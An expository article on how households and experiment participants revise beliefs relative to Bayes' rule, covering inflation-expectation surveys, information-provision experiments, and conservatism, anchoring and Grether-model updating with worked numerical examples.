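# Bayesian and non-Bayesian belief updating in economic surveys and experiments: anchoring, conservatism and Grether's model

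## Beliefs, Bayes' rule and surveys of economic expectations

Belief updating is the revision of a belief when new information arrives. For example, a household that expected 4% inflation might lower its forecast after reading that the official rate is 2%. Bayes' rule, a result of probability theory, specifies how large the revision should be, given what the person believed beforehand and how informative the news is. Economists compare people's actual revisions with the rule in laboratory tasks where the experimenter discloses every probability, in surveys where researchers show respondents a fact, and in forecasts that the same people report month after month. They study this because decisions on saving, hiring, wages and prices depend on expectations, and any model of those decisions needs an assumption about how expectations change.

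People often depart from Bayes' rule. Some models of these departures shift the Bayesian answer toward a fixed belief, which is called anchored updating. Another, the Grether model, gives the prior belief and the evidence different weights from those in Bayes' rule. All of these models modify Bayes' rule, so this section explains the rule first.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

A prior is a person's belief before a piece of information arrives, and a posterior is the belief afterwards. The information itself is the signal. When two hypotheses compete, the rule has a short form in odds, meaning the probability of one hypothesis divided by the probability of the other:

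posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the signal is if the first hypothesis is true than if the second is.

Suppose urn A holds three red balls and one blue, and urn B holds one red and three blue. An experimenter picks A with probability 1/4 and B with probability 3/4, hides the choice, and draws a red ball. The prior odds for A are 1 to 3. A red ball is three times as probable from A as from B, so the likelihood ratio is 3, the posterior odds are 1 to 1, and the probability of A rises from 25% to 50%. Someone who answered 75% would have reasoned as if the two urns were equally likely before the draw, while someone who answered 30% would have given the red ball too little weight.

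If the experimenter puts the ball back and draws red again, the odds triple again and the probability of A reaches 75%. Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition, so each red ball adds log 3 to the log-odds of A, whatever the observer believed before. Economists who run such tasks rely on this property to separate the effect of the ball from that of the prior.

Economists use Bayes' rule as the benchmark for belief updating because it follows from the definition of conditional probability and gives one exact posterior for every prior and signal. Researchers can therefore measure the size and direction of departures from it. A wrong belief does not by itself violate the rule, which specifies how to update a prior but not which prior to hold.

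*Tell Me Something I Don't Already Know* (Weber, Candia and colleagues, 2025) reports that American and euro-area households surveyed in years of low inflation greatly overestimated it. The paper still models these households as Bayesians. In the paper's account, many people had not looked up the official figure because doing so takes effort and brings little benefit when inflation is low.

### The normal learning formula

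Inflation and wages can take any value in a range, so a belief about them is a whole distribution. The usual treatment assumes that the prior is a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and that the person regards the signal as the true value plus some normally distributed noise. Bayes' rule then reduces to a weighted average. Vilfort and Zhang (2024), in *Interpreting TSLS Estimators in Information Provision Experiments*, set out the version that many survey experiments use:

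posterior mean = r × signal + (1 − r) × prior mean

r = prior variance / (prior variance + signal noise variance)

Variance measures how spread out a distribution is, so a person with a large prior variance is unsure. The weight r, which lies between 0 and 1, is the learning rate. The posterior variance is (1 − r) times the prior variance, so uncertainty also shrinks.

Suppose a household has a prior mean of 4% and sees a signal of 2%. If the prior and noise variances are equal, r is 1/2, the posterior mean is 3%, and the posterior variance is half the prior variance. If the household thinks the noise variance is three times its prior variance, r falls to 1/4 and the posterior mean is 3.5%. If it thinks the noise variance is one third of its prior variance, r is 3/4 and the posterior mean is 2.5%. All three revisions follow Bayes' rule. The noise variance is the household's own judgment of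 the source, so people who distrust official statistics may revise their expectations very little and still be Bayesian.

Subtracting the prior mean from both sides gives a form that is handy for survey work:

posterior mean − prior mean = r × (signal − prior mean)

The bracket on the right is the perception gap, here −2 percentage points. The revision is proportional to the gap, with the same r for small and large gaps, because the distributions are normal. A Bayesian with a differently shaped prior might discount a figure very far from what she expected.

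The posterior variance does not depend on the signal's value, so a household that expects 4% and then reads 4% keeps its forecast but becomes more certain of it. A researcher who records only the forecast will miss this change. The formula also assumes that the signal is new information. In the model of Weber and colleagues, a respondent who already knew the figure has already used it, and should not update at all when a researcher shows it again.

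### What the surveys ask, and whom

To put numbers into these formulas, researchers have to ask people what they believe, and the form of the question limits how much researchers can learn about those beliefs.

The easiest form for respondents is a verbal scale, such as one from "very low" to "very high". Haaland, Roth and Wohlfart (2021), in *Designing Information Provision Experiments*, object that people mean different things by such words. A respondent who calls the immigrant share of the US population "high" may be thinking of 8% or of 30%. If a researcher then gives the respondent the figure of 12%, nobody can tell whether the respondent should revise up or down.

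A point forecast removes this difficulty. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which has run a monthly household survey since June 2013, first asks whether there will be inflation or deflation over the next twelve months and then asks for a best guess of the rate. Armantier, Topa and colleagues (2017), in *An Overview of the Survey of Consumer Expectations*, explain why the bank asks about "inflation" when the older University of Michigan survey asks about "prices in general". Their earlier research found that the Michigan wording leads some people to think of particular things they buy, and that those people tend to give extreme answers. However, a point forecast doesn't show how uncertain the respondent is. It is also unclear whether she is reporting the mean, the median or the most likely value of her beliefs, whereas the learning formula is about means.

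The New York Fed also asks people for the "percent chance" that inflation over the next twelve months will fall in each of several ranges: 12% or more, 8% to 12%, 4% to 8%, 2% to 4%, 0% to 2%, and further ranges for deflation. McAndrews (2014) reproduces the wording in *New York Fed Survey of Consumer Expectations*. The bank's staff fit a smooth distribution to each person's answers and compute its mean, according to the question-and-answer page for the New York Fed's *Survey of Consumer Expectations (SCE)*. The mean often differs from the same person's point forecast.

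Weber and colleagues more crudely place each probability at the midpoint of its range. A respondent who puts 50% on the range from 2% to 4% and 50% on the range from 4% to 8% then has a mean of 4.5% and a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Squaring the 1.5 gives the prior variance used in the learning formula. The formula also uses the variance of the noise that the respondent attributes to the signal, which is harder to obtain because it depends on what the respondent thinks of the source. Haaland and colleagues advise asking respondents directly, at the end of the survey, how credible and accurate they found the information.

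A single probability fully describes a respondent's belief about an event that either happens or does not. For example, the New York Fed asks respondents how likely it is that the US stock market will be higher in twelve months. Their answers can be used directly in the odds form of Bayes' rule.

Researchers differ somewhat on how far to trust the general public's answers to probability questions. Armantier and colleagues found that respondents were willing and able to answer them, and that the answers were largely consistent with simple laws of probability. Haaland and colleagues are warier because many people have trouble with probabilities, the answers depend on how the researcher divides the ranges, and the questions take time, which may lead some respondents to give up. A common compromise is to ask people for a point forecast and then have them rate how sure they are.

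Households are the largest group of respondents. The New York Fed interviews about 1,200 household heads a month, each for up to twelve months. The European Central Bank's consumer survey reaches about 19,000 households in eleven countries, according to lecture slides by the economist Olivier Coibion (Coibion, in *Expectations Matter*). Surveys of firms ask similar questions but are smaller, with roughly 300 firms per round in an Atlanta Fed survey and about 1,000 in a quarterly Italian survey. A third group is professional forecasters, such as the panel of the US Survey of Professional Forecasters. Surveys asked professionals for probabilities over ranges well before they asked households.

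### Information-provision experiments

A panel survey records a respondent's forecasts in, say, March and April, but not what the respondent read or heard in between. In an information-provision experiment, researchers supply the signal themselves.

An experiment from the second quarter of 2018, which both Weber and colleagues and Coibion describe, shows the steps. The participants were American households in the Nielsen Homescan panel, whose purchases the market research company Nielsen tracks. The researchers first measured each household's prior by asking it to assign probabilities to ranges of future inflation. They then randomly divided the households into a control group, which read nothing, and other groups that each read one fact: the recent inflation rate, the Federal Reserve's inflation target, or the inflation forecast of the Fed's rate-setting committee. Every household then reported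 its expected inflation again, this time as a point forecast, which gave the posterior. The researchers compared the households' spending over the following months.

Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in their priors and in everything else, so a systematic difference between their later answers must come from the information that only one group saw. Researchers deliberately switch from probabilities to a point forecast because asking the identical question twice annoys some respondents so much that they leave, and leads others to guess what the researchers hope to find. But the two questions measure slightly different things, so even the control group's two answers may differ.

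In a passive control design, the control group receives no information. Vilfort and Zhang illustrate this with an experiment by Jäger and colleagues on German workers. The researchers asked workers what wage they would expect to find if they had to leave their job, then told only the treated workers the average wage of people with similar characteristics. They also recorded outcomes such as whether the workers intended to ask for a raise. In an active control design, each group receives different information. Roth and Wohlfart asked American households how likely a recession was, then showed one group an optimistic forecaster's probability and another group a pessimistic forecaster's.

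The learning formula shows how the two designs differ. Suppose r is 1/2 for everybody, the fact is an inflation rate of 2%, and three respondents have priors of 0%, 2% and 4%. Under passive control, their perception gaps are +2, 0 and −2 points, so the fact moves the first respondent up by one point, leaves the second unchanged and moves the third down by one point. The average effect is zero, although two of the three people learned something. The researcher can detect this learning only by measuring priors and sorting people by their gaps. Now suppose one group reads a forecast of 2% and the other a forecast of 3%. The 3% forecast leaves a respondent's expectation half a point higher than the 2% forecast would have. The respondent's prior affects this difference only if it affects r.

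Another advantage of active control is that the side effects of seeing any fact, such as paying more attention to the topic, having stronger feelings or being less uncertain, should be much the same in both groups. Haaland and colleagues still see uses for the passive design. A central bank deciding whether to publicise its target wants to know the effect of giving people the information compared with giving them none. Researchers who want to avoid deception also need two true statements for an active design, which do not exist for some topics. Vilfort and Zhang add that respondents must find the two statements equally credible, which limits how far apart the numbers can be.

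The perception gap is meaningful only if the fact and the prior concern the same quantity. A respondent who estimates discrimination in the housing market and then reads a figure for discrimination in the labour market may well revise her estimate, but the difference between her original estimate and that figure is a poor measure of how wrong she was.

### Senses of "anchoring"

Central bankers call expectations anchored when the public's long-run inflation forecasts remain stable, preferably near the target, while current inflation varies. As chair of the Federal Reserve, Jerome Powell used the word this way in April 2025, when he spoke of an obligation to "keep longer-term inflation expectations well anchored" (quoted by Coibion). This is not the sense of anchoring that matters for the study of updating rules. It describes the level and stability of forecasts and does not imply an error,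 since a Bayesian who is confident that the central bank will meet its target has good reason to ignore one month of high inflation.

The psychological sense of anchoring goes back to Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who in 1974 described people's habit of estimating an unknown quantity by starting from a number at hand, which may be irrelevant to the question, and adjusting too little. In survey experiments, the worry is that respondents simply move their answers toward whatever figure is on the screen.

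Anchored updating is a mathematical model in which the posterior is a weighted average of the Bayesian posterior and a fixed anchor belief. Vilfort and Zhang treat the psychological habit of anchoring as one case of this model. The person revises too little if the anchor is the prior, an error psychologists call conservatism, and too much if the anchor is the displayed number.

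## Three mathematical models of non-Bayesian updating

Most economic work on departures from Bayes' rule uses anchored updating, conservatism or the Grether model. Vilfort and Zhang define all three in an appendix, with parameters that may differ from person to person. Each formula reduces to Bayes' rule at particular parameter values, so a researcher can use one or two numbers to express how far someone departs from the rule.

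The same example illustrates all three models. A household puts a 20% chance on a recession next year and then reads an economic indicator that is correct 80% of the time, whether or not a recession is coming. After a warning, the prior odds of 1 to 4 and the likelihood ratio of 4 give posterior odds of 1 to 1, so a Bayesian household moves to 50%. After an all-clear, the likelihood ratio is 1/4 and the posterior odds are 1 to 16, so the household moves to about 6%.

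### Anchored updating and conservatism

The formula for anchored updating is

posterior = τ × anchor + (1 − τ) × Bayesian posterior

The weight τ ranges from 0, for a Bayesian, to 1, for a person who reports the anchor whatever the signal.

In the 1960s, the psychologists Lawrence Phillips and Ward Edwards introduced conservatism, in which the prior is the anchor. With τ = 0.4, a conservative household with a prior of 20% and a Bayesian posterior of 50% after reading a warning ends at 0.4 × 20% + 0.6 × 50% = 38%. Conservatism cannot produce overreaction, because a weighted average of the prior and the Bayesian posterior always lies between the two.

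If the household instead anchors on the 80% printed next to the warning, it overreacts and ends at 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 50% = 62%.

Vilfort and Zhang call anchored rules "affine" distortions of Bayes' rule, a term they take from de Clippel and Zhang's *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2022), which studies how a person with information can influence an audience that makes mistakes in probability. An affine function has a straight-line graph. The conservative household's posterior is 8% plus 0.6 times the Bayesian posterior, so ten extra percentage points in the Bayesian answer add six to the household's. Its posterior therefore stays between 8% and 68%, however strong the signal.

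### Grether's exponents

The economist David Grether wanted to test a claim by psychologists that people ignore prior information. In *Bayes rule as a descriptive model* (1980) he stated the claim in terms of a model more general than Bayes' rule. In Vilfort and Zhang's notation, the posterior probability of each hypothesis is proportional to

likelihood^χ1 × prior^χ0

where the likelihood is the probability of the signal if that hypothesis is true. Dividing by the sum over all hypotheses makes the probabilities add up to one. With two hypotheses the model is simpler in odds, and simpler still in logarithms:

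posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^χ1 × (prior odds)^χ0

log posterior odds = χ1 × log likelihood ratio + χ0 × log prior odds

Both exponents equal one for a Bayesian. A household underinfers if the likelihood exponent χ1 is below one and overinfers if it is above one. With χ1 = 0.5, the household takes the square root of the likelihood ratio, so it treats an indicator that is right 80% of the time as if it were right only 67%. After a warning, its posterior probability is 33%.

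A prior exponent χ0 below 1 represents base-rate neglect, and an exponent above 1 represents overuse of the prior. With χ0 = 0.5, prior odds of 1 to 4 become 1 to 2, so the household acts as if its prior had been 33%, and a warning raises its belief to 67%. Base-rate neglect pulls the prior toward equal odds, so it has no effect on a prior of 50%.

Many papers call the exponents α and β, but they don't all assign the letters the same way. In *On Prior Confidence and Belief Updating* (2024), α is the weight on the signal, whereas in Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin's *Base-Rate Neglect* (2019), it is the weight on the prior.

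In the Grether model, for a fixed prior, a person's posterior is a linear function of the Bayesian posterior on the log-odds scale, and therefore a nonlinear function of it on the probability scale. The curve runs from 0% to 100%, so a strong enough signal can bring even a person with severe underinference close to certainty.

The table compares the rules. The last column is the average posterior, weighted by the true chances of a warning (32%) and an all-clear (68%).

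| Rule | After a warning | After an all-clear | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayes' rule | 50% | 6% | 20% |
| Conservatism, τ = 0.4 | 38% | 12% | 20% |
| Underinference, χ1 = 0.5 | 33% | 11% | 18% |
| Overinference, χ1 = 1.5 | 67% | 3% | 23% |
| Base-rate neglect, χ0 = 0.5 | 67% | 11% | 29% |
| Both exponents 0.5 | 50% | 20% | 30% |

A household with both exponents at 0.5 reports the same belief as a Bayesian after a warning, because it gives too little weight to both the warning and its low prior, and the two errors cancel. After an all-clear they don't cancel, and the household's belief stays at 20% when it should fall to 6%. Overinference and base-rate neglect are different errors, but both lead to a belief of 67% after a warning.

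A Bayesian's average posterior equals her prior, so she cannot expect to change her mind in a particular direction. Economists call this the martingale property. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) points out that conservatism preserves it, because a conservative posterior is a weighted average of the prior and the Bayesian posterior, which itself averages to the prior. The Grether rules in the table all violate it. Before reading an indicator, the household with base-rate neglect can expect its estimate of the recession risk to rise by nine points.

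### How conservatism differs from underinference

Conservatism and underinference are different rules, though both make people revise their beliefs too little and economists sometimes use the words interchangeably. The difference between them grows with the strength of the evidence.

Suppose a person starts at 50% and is conservative with τ = 0.4. A researcher who assumes the Grether model can calculate the likelihood exponent that would produce each of the person's answers.

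| Accuracy of the signal | Bayesian posterior | Conservative posterior | Implied χ1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 60% | 56% | 0.59 |
| 70% | 70% | 62% | 0.58 |
| 80% | 80% | 68% | 0.54 |
| 90% | 90% | 74% | 0.48 |
| 95% | 95% | 77% | 0.41 |

The person's τ never changes, but she seems to underinfer more as signals become more accurate because a conservative person's beliefs have a ceiling, which is 80% in this case. As the signal's accuracy approaches 100%, the log-odds under Bayes' rule grow without limit, while hers remain bounded.

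The implied exponent also depends on whether the news agrees with the prior. The conservative household that began at 20% has an implied exponent of 0.65 after a warning and 0.47 after an all-clear. A researcher who fitted the Grether model to each answer separately might conclude that the household gives more weight to bad news than to good news, even though it uses the same τ for both.

The models also differ in whether it matters if people process several signals one at a time or together. Suppose the person who starts at 50% sees two warnings, each with an accuracy of 80%. If she is conservative with τ = 0.4 and updates after each warning, she moves to 68% and then to 81%. If she sees both warnings together and updates once, she reaches only 76%. A person with χ1 = 0.5 and χ0 = 1 reaches 80% either way, because the log-odds add up. Cripps, in *Divisible Updating*, calls a rule divisible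 if breaking a composite signal into parts leaves the final belief unchanged. Bayes' rule is divisible, and so is underinference when the prior exponent is one. Conservatism and base-rate neglect are not, so anyone who uses these models must specify when people update.

Experiments give some reason to doubt that people's updating is divisible. *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models* (Bervoets, Faure and Renou, 2024) cites a review by Daniel Benjamin, who found that people end up with different beliefs depending on whether they see the same observations one at a time or all at once. Underinference alone cannot produce that pattern.

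### When favourable evidence lowers a confident belief

Base-rate neglect can lead a person to raise her estimate of a risk after seeing evidence that should lower it, which Benjamin, Bodoh-Creed and Rabin call the extreme moderation effect. Suppose 5% of people have a disease and a test for it is right 90% of the time. A negative result should lower a person's estimate of her own risk from 5% to less than 1%. If she ignores the base rate completely, she reasons only from the accuracy of the test and concludes that her risk is 10%, twice her estimate before the test.

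Milder neglect can have the same effect. Updating has two parts in the Grether model: the person shrinks her prior log-odds toward zero, and then adds the evidence. If the evidence is weaker than the shrinkage, she ends up less confident than she began, even though the evidence supports her view. When χ1 = 1, this happens whenever

likelihood ratio < (prior odds)^(1 − χ0)

For a prior of 90% and χ0 = 0.5, the threshold is a likelihood ratio of 3. A favourable signal with 70% accuracy has a likelihood ratio of 2.3, so it lowers her belief from 90% to 87.5%, while a Bayesian's belief would rise to 95%. An uninformative signal lowers her belief from 90% to 75%. Benjamin and colleagues prove that for every favourable signal short of conclusive proof, some prior is strong enough to produce this reversal.

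They found support for the prediction in data that the psychologists Dale Griffin and Amos Tversky published in 1992. Participants judged whether a spun coin was biased 60% toward heads or 60% toward tails. Some were told that the chance of a heads bias was 90% and then saw the results of ten spins. Six heads should have raised their confidence to 95%, but the median answer was 70%. Seven heads should have raised it to 98%, but the median was 85%. Five heads carry no information about the bias and should have left confidence at 90%, but the median was 60%.

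The other evidence is weaker. In an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel, eight of ten urns held mostly blue beads, and three of four beads drawn from a randomly chosen urn were blue. This sample raised the correct probability that the urn was mostly blue from 80% to 97%. The most common answer was 75%, but only 14 of 54 participants gave it, and some of them may have just repeated the share of blue beads in the sample, which was also 75%.

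Neither conservatism nor underinference could make confidence fall in these cases. A conservative person would stay between the prior and the Bayesian answer, and a person who only underinfers would still move in the right direction. The Griffin and Tversky medians therefore point to a prior exponent below one, whatever other errors the participants made.

On average across all possible results, base-rate neglect also makes beliefs move more than a Bayesian's while reducing uncertainty by less. In the medical example, a positive result should raise the person's estimate from 5% to 32%, but complete neglect raises it to 90%. However, 86% of results are negative, and these leave her less sure that she is healthy than she should be.

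The model's predictions also depend on how a person divides up the possibilities, which is awkward. Benjamin and colleagues describe a manager who wonders whether one employee, Heidi, is at least as effective as another. Suppose the manager starts at 50%, has a prior exponent of 0.5, and receives uninformative news. If she considers only the two hypotheses "at least as effective" and "less effective", she stays at 50%. If she instead splits the second hypothesis into "less effective but competent" and "less effective and incompetent", with 25% on each, the same news lowers her belief that Heidi is at least as effective to 41%, because taking square roots raises small probabilities proportionally more than large ones. Conservatism doesn't have this problem, since weighted averages of probabilities add up however she groups the hypotheses.

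### What each rule requires of behaviour

It is easy to write a formula that fits a few answers, so theorists have looked for axioms, which are simple conditions on behaviour that hold if and only if a person follows a given rule. They usually state these conditions in terms of choices between bets, from which they can infer beliefs.

For someone who maximises expected utility, Bayes' rule is equivalent to two conditions. Dynamic consistency means that a person who plans to switch to another bet if some event happens still wants to switch once it has happened. Consequentialism means that a person who learns that an event has happened cares only about what each bet pays in that event.

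Kovach (2021), in *Conservative Updating*, weakens dynamic consistency. His example is a woman who favours coal power but concedes that alternative energy would be better if climate change is occurring. She then learns that the scientific consensus is that it is. A Bayesian would follow her earlier plan and switch to alternative energy, while a conservative person may stick with coal because she does not fully accept the news. Kovach's axiom, dynamic conservatism, allows her to break the plan only if it conflicts with her original preference. If she had originally favoured alternative energy, the news could not turn her toward coal. He proves that an expected-utility maximiser satisfies the axiom exactly when her posterior is a weighted average of her prior and the Bayesian posterior.

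Kovach's theorem allows the weight on the prior, τ, to vary with the news; a single fixed τ requires a further axiom. In his numerical example, a person puts 62.5% on state R, and Bayes' rule would take her to 80% after a supporting signal and 33% after an opposing one. If her weight on the prior is 0.2 after the supporting signal and 0.6 after the opposing one, she moves to 77% or 51% instead, so she still leans toward R after evidence that should have changed her mind. Conservatism with varying weights can therefore look like confirmation bias, the habit of accepting welcome evidence more readily than unwelcome evidence.

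Extending the formula to overreaction is difficult because it requires a negative weight on the prior, which can produce probabilities below 0 or above 1. A household with a weight of −0.5 that reads an all-clear would put the chance of recession at 1.5 × 5.9% − 0.5 × 20%, or about −1%. Kovach leaves open the behavioural foundations of overreaction in his framework.

Epstein (2005), in *An Axiomatic Model of Non-Bayesian Updating*, models overreaction as a temptation. His investor knows that bad news about shares will make her panic. When the news comes, she is tempted to see it as worse than she would have judged it in advance, and she acts on a compromise between the two views. Because she foresees this, she would pay a manager to hold her portfolio, and her willingness to pay reveals how she updates. Epstein argues that departing from Bayes' rule is a mistake when the probabilities are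 objective, as in an urn experiment, but that when they are a matter of personal judgment, a person can rationally revise her view of what a signal means. Epstein, Noor and Sandroni (2008), in *Non-Bayesian updating*, extend the approach to many periods and to people who give too much weight to either the prior or the data.

The model in *Inertial Updating* (Dominiak, Kovach and Tserenjigmid, 2023) satisfies consequentialism, which conservatism violates. A person who learns that some possibilities are ruled out considers only beliefs that give them zero probability, and chooses the one closest to her prior. One family of distance measures gives Bayes' rule, and another gives Bayes' rule applied to a distorted prior. Suppose three states have probabilities of 60%, 35% and 5%, and the person learns that the first is false. Bayes' rule puts 87.5% on the second state. Raising the prior probabilities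 to the power 0.8 before updating, which is equivalent to a Grether model with both exponents at 0.8, gives 82.6%.

The Grether model also requires the posterior odds between two hypotheses to depend only on their priors and likelihoods. Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating without Complete Trust*, note that conditions of this kind underlie the axiomatic derivations of the model. Conservatism violates this requirement. Suppose three hypotheses A, B and C are equally likely, and a signal has probability 0.6 under A and 0.2 under B. For a conservative person with τ = 0.4, the posterior odds of A against B are 2.1 if the signal is impossible under C and 1.7 if it has probability 0.8 under C. Bayes' rule gives odds of 3 in both cases.

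Kenneth Chan's *An Axiomatic Model and Test of Belief Updating* directly tests some of the axioms in problems where signals and hypotheses have a natural order, so that higher signals always favour higher hypotheses. He shows that a rule is Bayesian if it preserves this ordering and has the martingale property. It is a Grether rule if higher signals and higher priors both lead to higher posteriors in the same sense. Participants in his experiment broadly satisfied the ordering conditions. People who satisfy those conditions but are not Bayesian must violate the martingale property, so the result supports the Grether model over conservatism, which keeps that property.

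Other evidence counts against all these rules in their standard form. Under conservatism and the Grether model, as under Bayes' rule, only the ratio of the likelihoods matters, a property Noor and Yang call homogeneity. A signal with probabilities of 80% and 20% under two hypotheses should therefore have the same effect as one with probabilities of 8% and 2%. Noor and Yang cite a 2026 experiment by Saeed in which making a signal proportionally rarer under both hypotheses changed people's average posteriors.

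Their explanation is that people do not fully trust what they are told about the signal. For example, an email from a work acquaintance asking for money is so improbable that the recipient suspects a scam. Suppose a person puts half the weight on the stated probabilities and half on the possibility that the signal appears at random with probability 50%. Starting from even odds, she moves to 65% after the 80-and-20 signal but only to 53% after the 8-and-2 signal. She applies Bayes' rule throughout, but an experimenter who assumes she fully trusts the stated probabilities would record underreaction that grows as signals become rarer.

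### Learning from a long series of signals

A Bayesian who keeps receiving informative signals eventually learns the truth if it is among the hypotheses she considers. The non-Bayesian rules have different long-run outcomes.

Under base-rate neglect, a person's beliefs never settle but continue to swing with the latest few signals, however many she has seen. Benjamin and colleagues assume that each posterior becomes the next prior, so she discounts every old signal again whenever a new one arrives. With χ0 = 0.5, a signal has half its weight after one more signal and a quarter after two. Even an endless run of red balls, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, cannot raise her odds above 9 to 1, a probability of 90%.

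A conservative person does learn the truth if it is among her hypotheses. Larry Epstein and co-authors proved this in 2010 for people who always underreact, as long as the weight they give to each new signal does not depend on the signal itself. Bervoets and colleagues examine what happens when none of her hypotheses is exactly right. Their updating rule is conservatism applied at every step:

new belief = (1 − γ) × old belief + γ × Bayesian update of the old belief

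The weight γ, which corresponds to 1 − τ, falls toward zero as observations accumulate. It must fall fast enough for random fluctuations to die out and slowly enough that she never stops learning. Weights of 1/n and 1/√n after n observations each meet both conditions.

Suppose a coin lands heads two thirds of the time, but an observer thinks that the chance of heads is either 3/4 or 1/4. A Bayesian becomes certain of 3/4, the closer of the two, and so permanently overestimates the chance of heads. A conservative observer's belief in 3/4 approaches 5/6, so her predicted chance of heads approaches 5/6 × 3/4 + 1/6 × 1/4 = 2/3, the true value. Bervoets and colleagues prove more generally that a conservative observer's predictions converge to the mixture of her hypotheses that is closest to the truth, while a Bayesian's converge to the single closest hypothesis. Closeness here means a small Kullback–Leibler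 divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution predicts data drawn from another.

This is because a Bayesian draws every conclusion her hypotheses support, including false ones when the hypotheses are wrong. Someone who makes smaller revisions avoids ruling out an alternative that still helps her predict.

Better predictions do not always mean more accurate beliefs about the underlying state. In another of their examples, a person misunderstands a signal that appears two thirds of the time in the true state. If she thinks it appears 10% of the time in that state and 90% of the time in the other, a Bayesian becomes certain of the wrong state, while a conservative person's belief in the true state settles at 7/24, or about 29%. If she instead thinks it appears 90% of the time in the true state and 10% of the time in the other, the signal points to the true state,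 but less reliably than she thinks. A Bayesian then becomes certain of the true state, while a conservative person's belief in it settles at 17/24, or about 71%. Conservatism prevents certainty in both cases, but it helps only in the first, where the Bayesian is certain of the wrong state.

The result also depends on her weights. With a constant γ, the belief in the coin example never converges but keeps moving around the right prediction, staying closer to it when γ is smaller. If she gives more weight to observations that agree with her current view, her belief can settle at more than one value, such as 30% or certainty in one example with two states.

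Underinference does not give the same protection. *Variational Bayes and non-Bayesian Updating* (2024) notes that some statisticians recommend a likelihood exponent below one, with the prior exponent at one, as a safeguard against a wrong model. But Bervoets and colleagues show that when one hypothesis is closest to the truth, a person who follows this rule becomes certain of it, as a Bayesian does. With an exponent of 0.5, the coin observer's log-odds for 3/4 grow half as fast as a Bayesian's but still without limit, so she ends up predicting 75% heads.

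## What reported beliefs can reveal about the updating rule

When a household reads a recession indicator with a stated accuracy of 80%, there is one correct way to update its beliefs. There is no single correct way when it reads last year's inflation rate, because it has to judge for itself how well that figure predicts next year's rate and how far to trust the statistics office. Many surveys record neither judgment, so a small revision may be a mistake or a correct response to a source that the household distrusts.

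### The Grether model with normal beliefs

The normal learning formula makes the problem exact. Let the prior have mean m and variance v, and let the signal s have noise variance n. The prior density at a value x is proportional to exp(−(x − m)²/2v), and the likelihood is proportional to exp(−(s − x)²/2n). Raising an exponential to a power multiplies its exponent, so the Grether posterior is proportional to

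exp(−χ1(s − x)²/2n − χ0(x − m)²/2v)

A Bayesian with a prior variance of v/χ0 and a noise variance of n/χ1 would reach exactly this posterior. Putting those two variances into the learning formula gives

weight on the signal = v / (v + n × χ0/χ1)

posterior variance = 1 / (χ0/v + χ1/n)

The exponents affect the weight only through their ratio, χ1/χ0. A person whose exponents are both 1/2 reports the same mean as a Bayesian, although her posterior variance is twice as large. A researcher also can't separate this ratio from the noise using the weight alone. If v is 4 and a respondent gives the signal a weight of 1/4, the researcher can work out that n × χ0/χ1 equals 12, but not the individual values of n, χ0 and χ1.

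Collecting more answers of the same kind does not help distinguish a conservative person from a Bayesian. Both revise their mean by a fixed fraction of the perception gap, which is the learning rate for a Bayesian and (1 − τ) times that rate for a conservative person. In either case, a researcher who used a hundred different signals would observe the same fraction a hundred times.

### Four respondents with the same answer

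Four respondents each have a prior mean of 4% and a prior variance of 4, and see a signal of 2% whose true noise variance is 4. A Bayesian who knew the noise variance would move to 3%. All four report 3.5%, for different reasons. The last column shows how uncertain they would have been after a signal of −2%, which would have moved all four to 2.5%.

| Respondent | Noise variance she assumes | Posterior variance, signal of 2% | Posterior variance, signal of −2% |
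| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bayesian who distrusts the source | 12 | 3 | 3 |
| Underinference, χ1 = 1/3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Overuse of the prior, χ0 = 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Conservatism, τ = 0.5 | 4 | 3.25 | 5.25 |

The conservative respondent's uncertainty depends on the signal because her posterior is an even mixture of two distributions. These are her prior, with mean 4% and variance 4, and the Bayesian posterior, with mean 3% and variance 2. The average variance is 3, and the one-point distance between the means adds 0.25, for a total of 3.25. After a signal of −2%, the Bayesian posterior has a mean of 1%, so the means are three points apart, which adds 2.25 and brings the total to 5.25. Any signal more than four points from her prior mean leaves her less certain than before.

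Asking respondents how uncertain they are therefore adds real information. In the Grether model, a researcher can combine the weight on the signal with the two variances to recover the prior exponent:

χ0 = (1 − weight on the signal) × prior variance / posterior variance

This gives 3 for the respondent who overuses her prior and 1 for both the distrustful Bayesian and the underinferring respondent. If it is mistakenly applied to the conservative respondent, it gives 0.92 after the signal of 2% and 0.57 after the signal of −2%. An estimate that changes with the size of the surprise is a sign that the Grether model is the wrong one.

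However, no question about inflation can distinguish the distrustful Bayesian from the underinferring respondent, because they differ only in what they think of the source. Both report the same mean and variance after every signal, since the data identify only χ1/n, which is 1/12 for both.

Conservatism is also harder to detect in practice than the table suggests. Variances of 3 and 3.25 correspond to standard deviations of 1.73 and 1.80 percentage points, and a survey that sorts inflation into ranges two or four points wide is unlikely to reveal the difference. After the signal of −2%, the conservative respondent's standard deviation is 2.29 points, so researchers need some surprising signals to see the pattern.

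Comparing respondents with different prior uncertainty is another way to distinguish conservatism from the Grether model, provided that they attribute the same noise to the source. Someone with a prior variance of 12 would put a weight of 1/2 on the signal if she underinferred with χ1 = 1/3, but only 3/8 if she were conservative with τ = 0.5. A respondent with almost no idea about inflation would adopt the signal nearly in full under the Grether model, but would move at most halfway towards it under conservatism with τ = 0.5.

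Researchers who observe only a total, such as aggregate consumption or investment, can infer less about how people update. *Imprecision Attenuates Updating* (2025) studies the average of many people's posterior means when each person receives her own noisy signal. This average lies between the true value and the prior mean. Greater confidence in the signals moves it toward the true value, and a more precise prior moves it toward the prior mean, so an average that barely responds to events could reflect either weak trust in the news or strong prior opinions. Overrating the signals brings the average closer to the true value, because individual errors cancel out across the population.

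### How little Bayes' rule excludes

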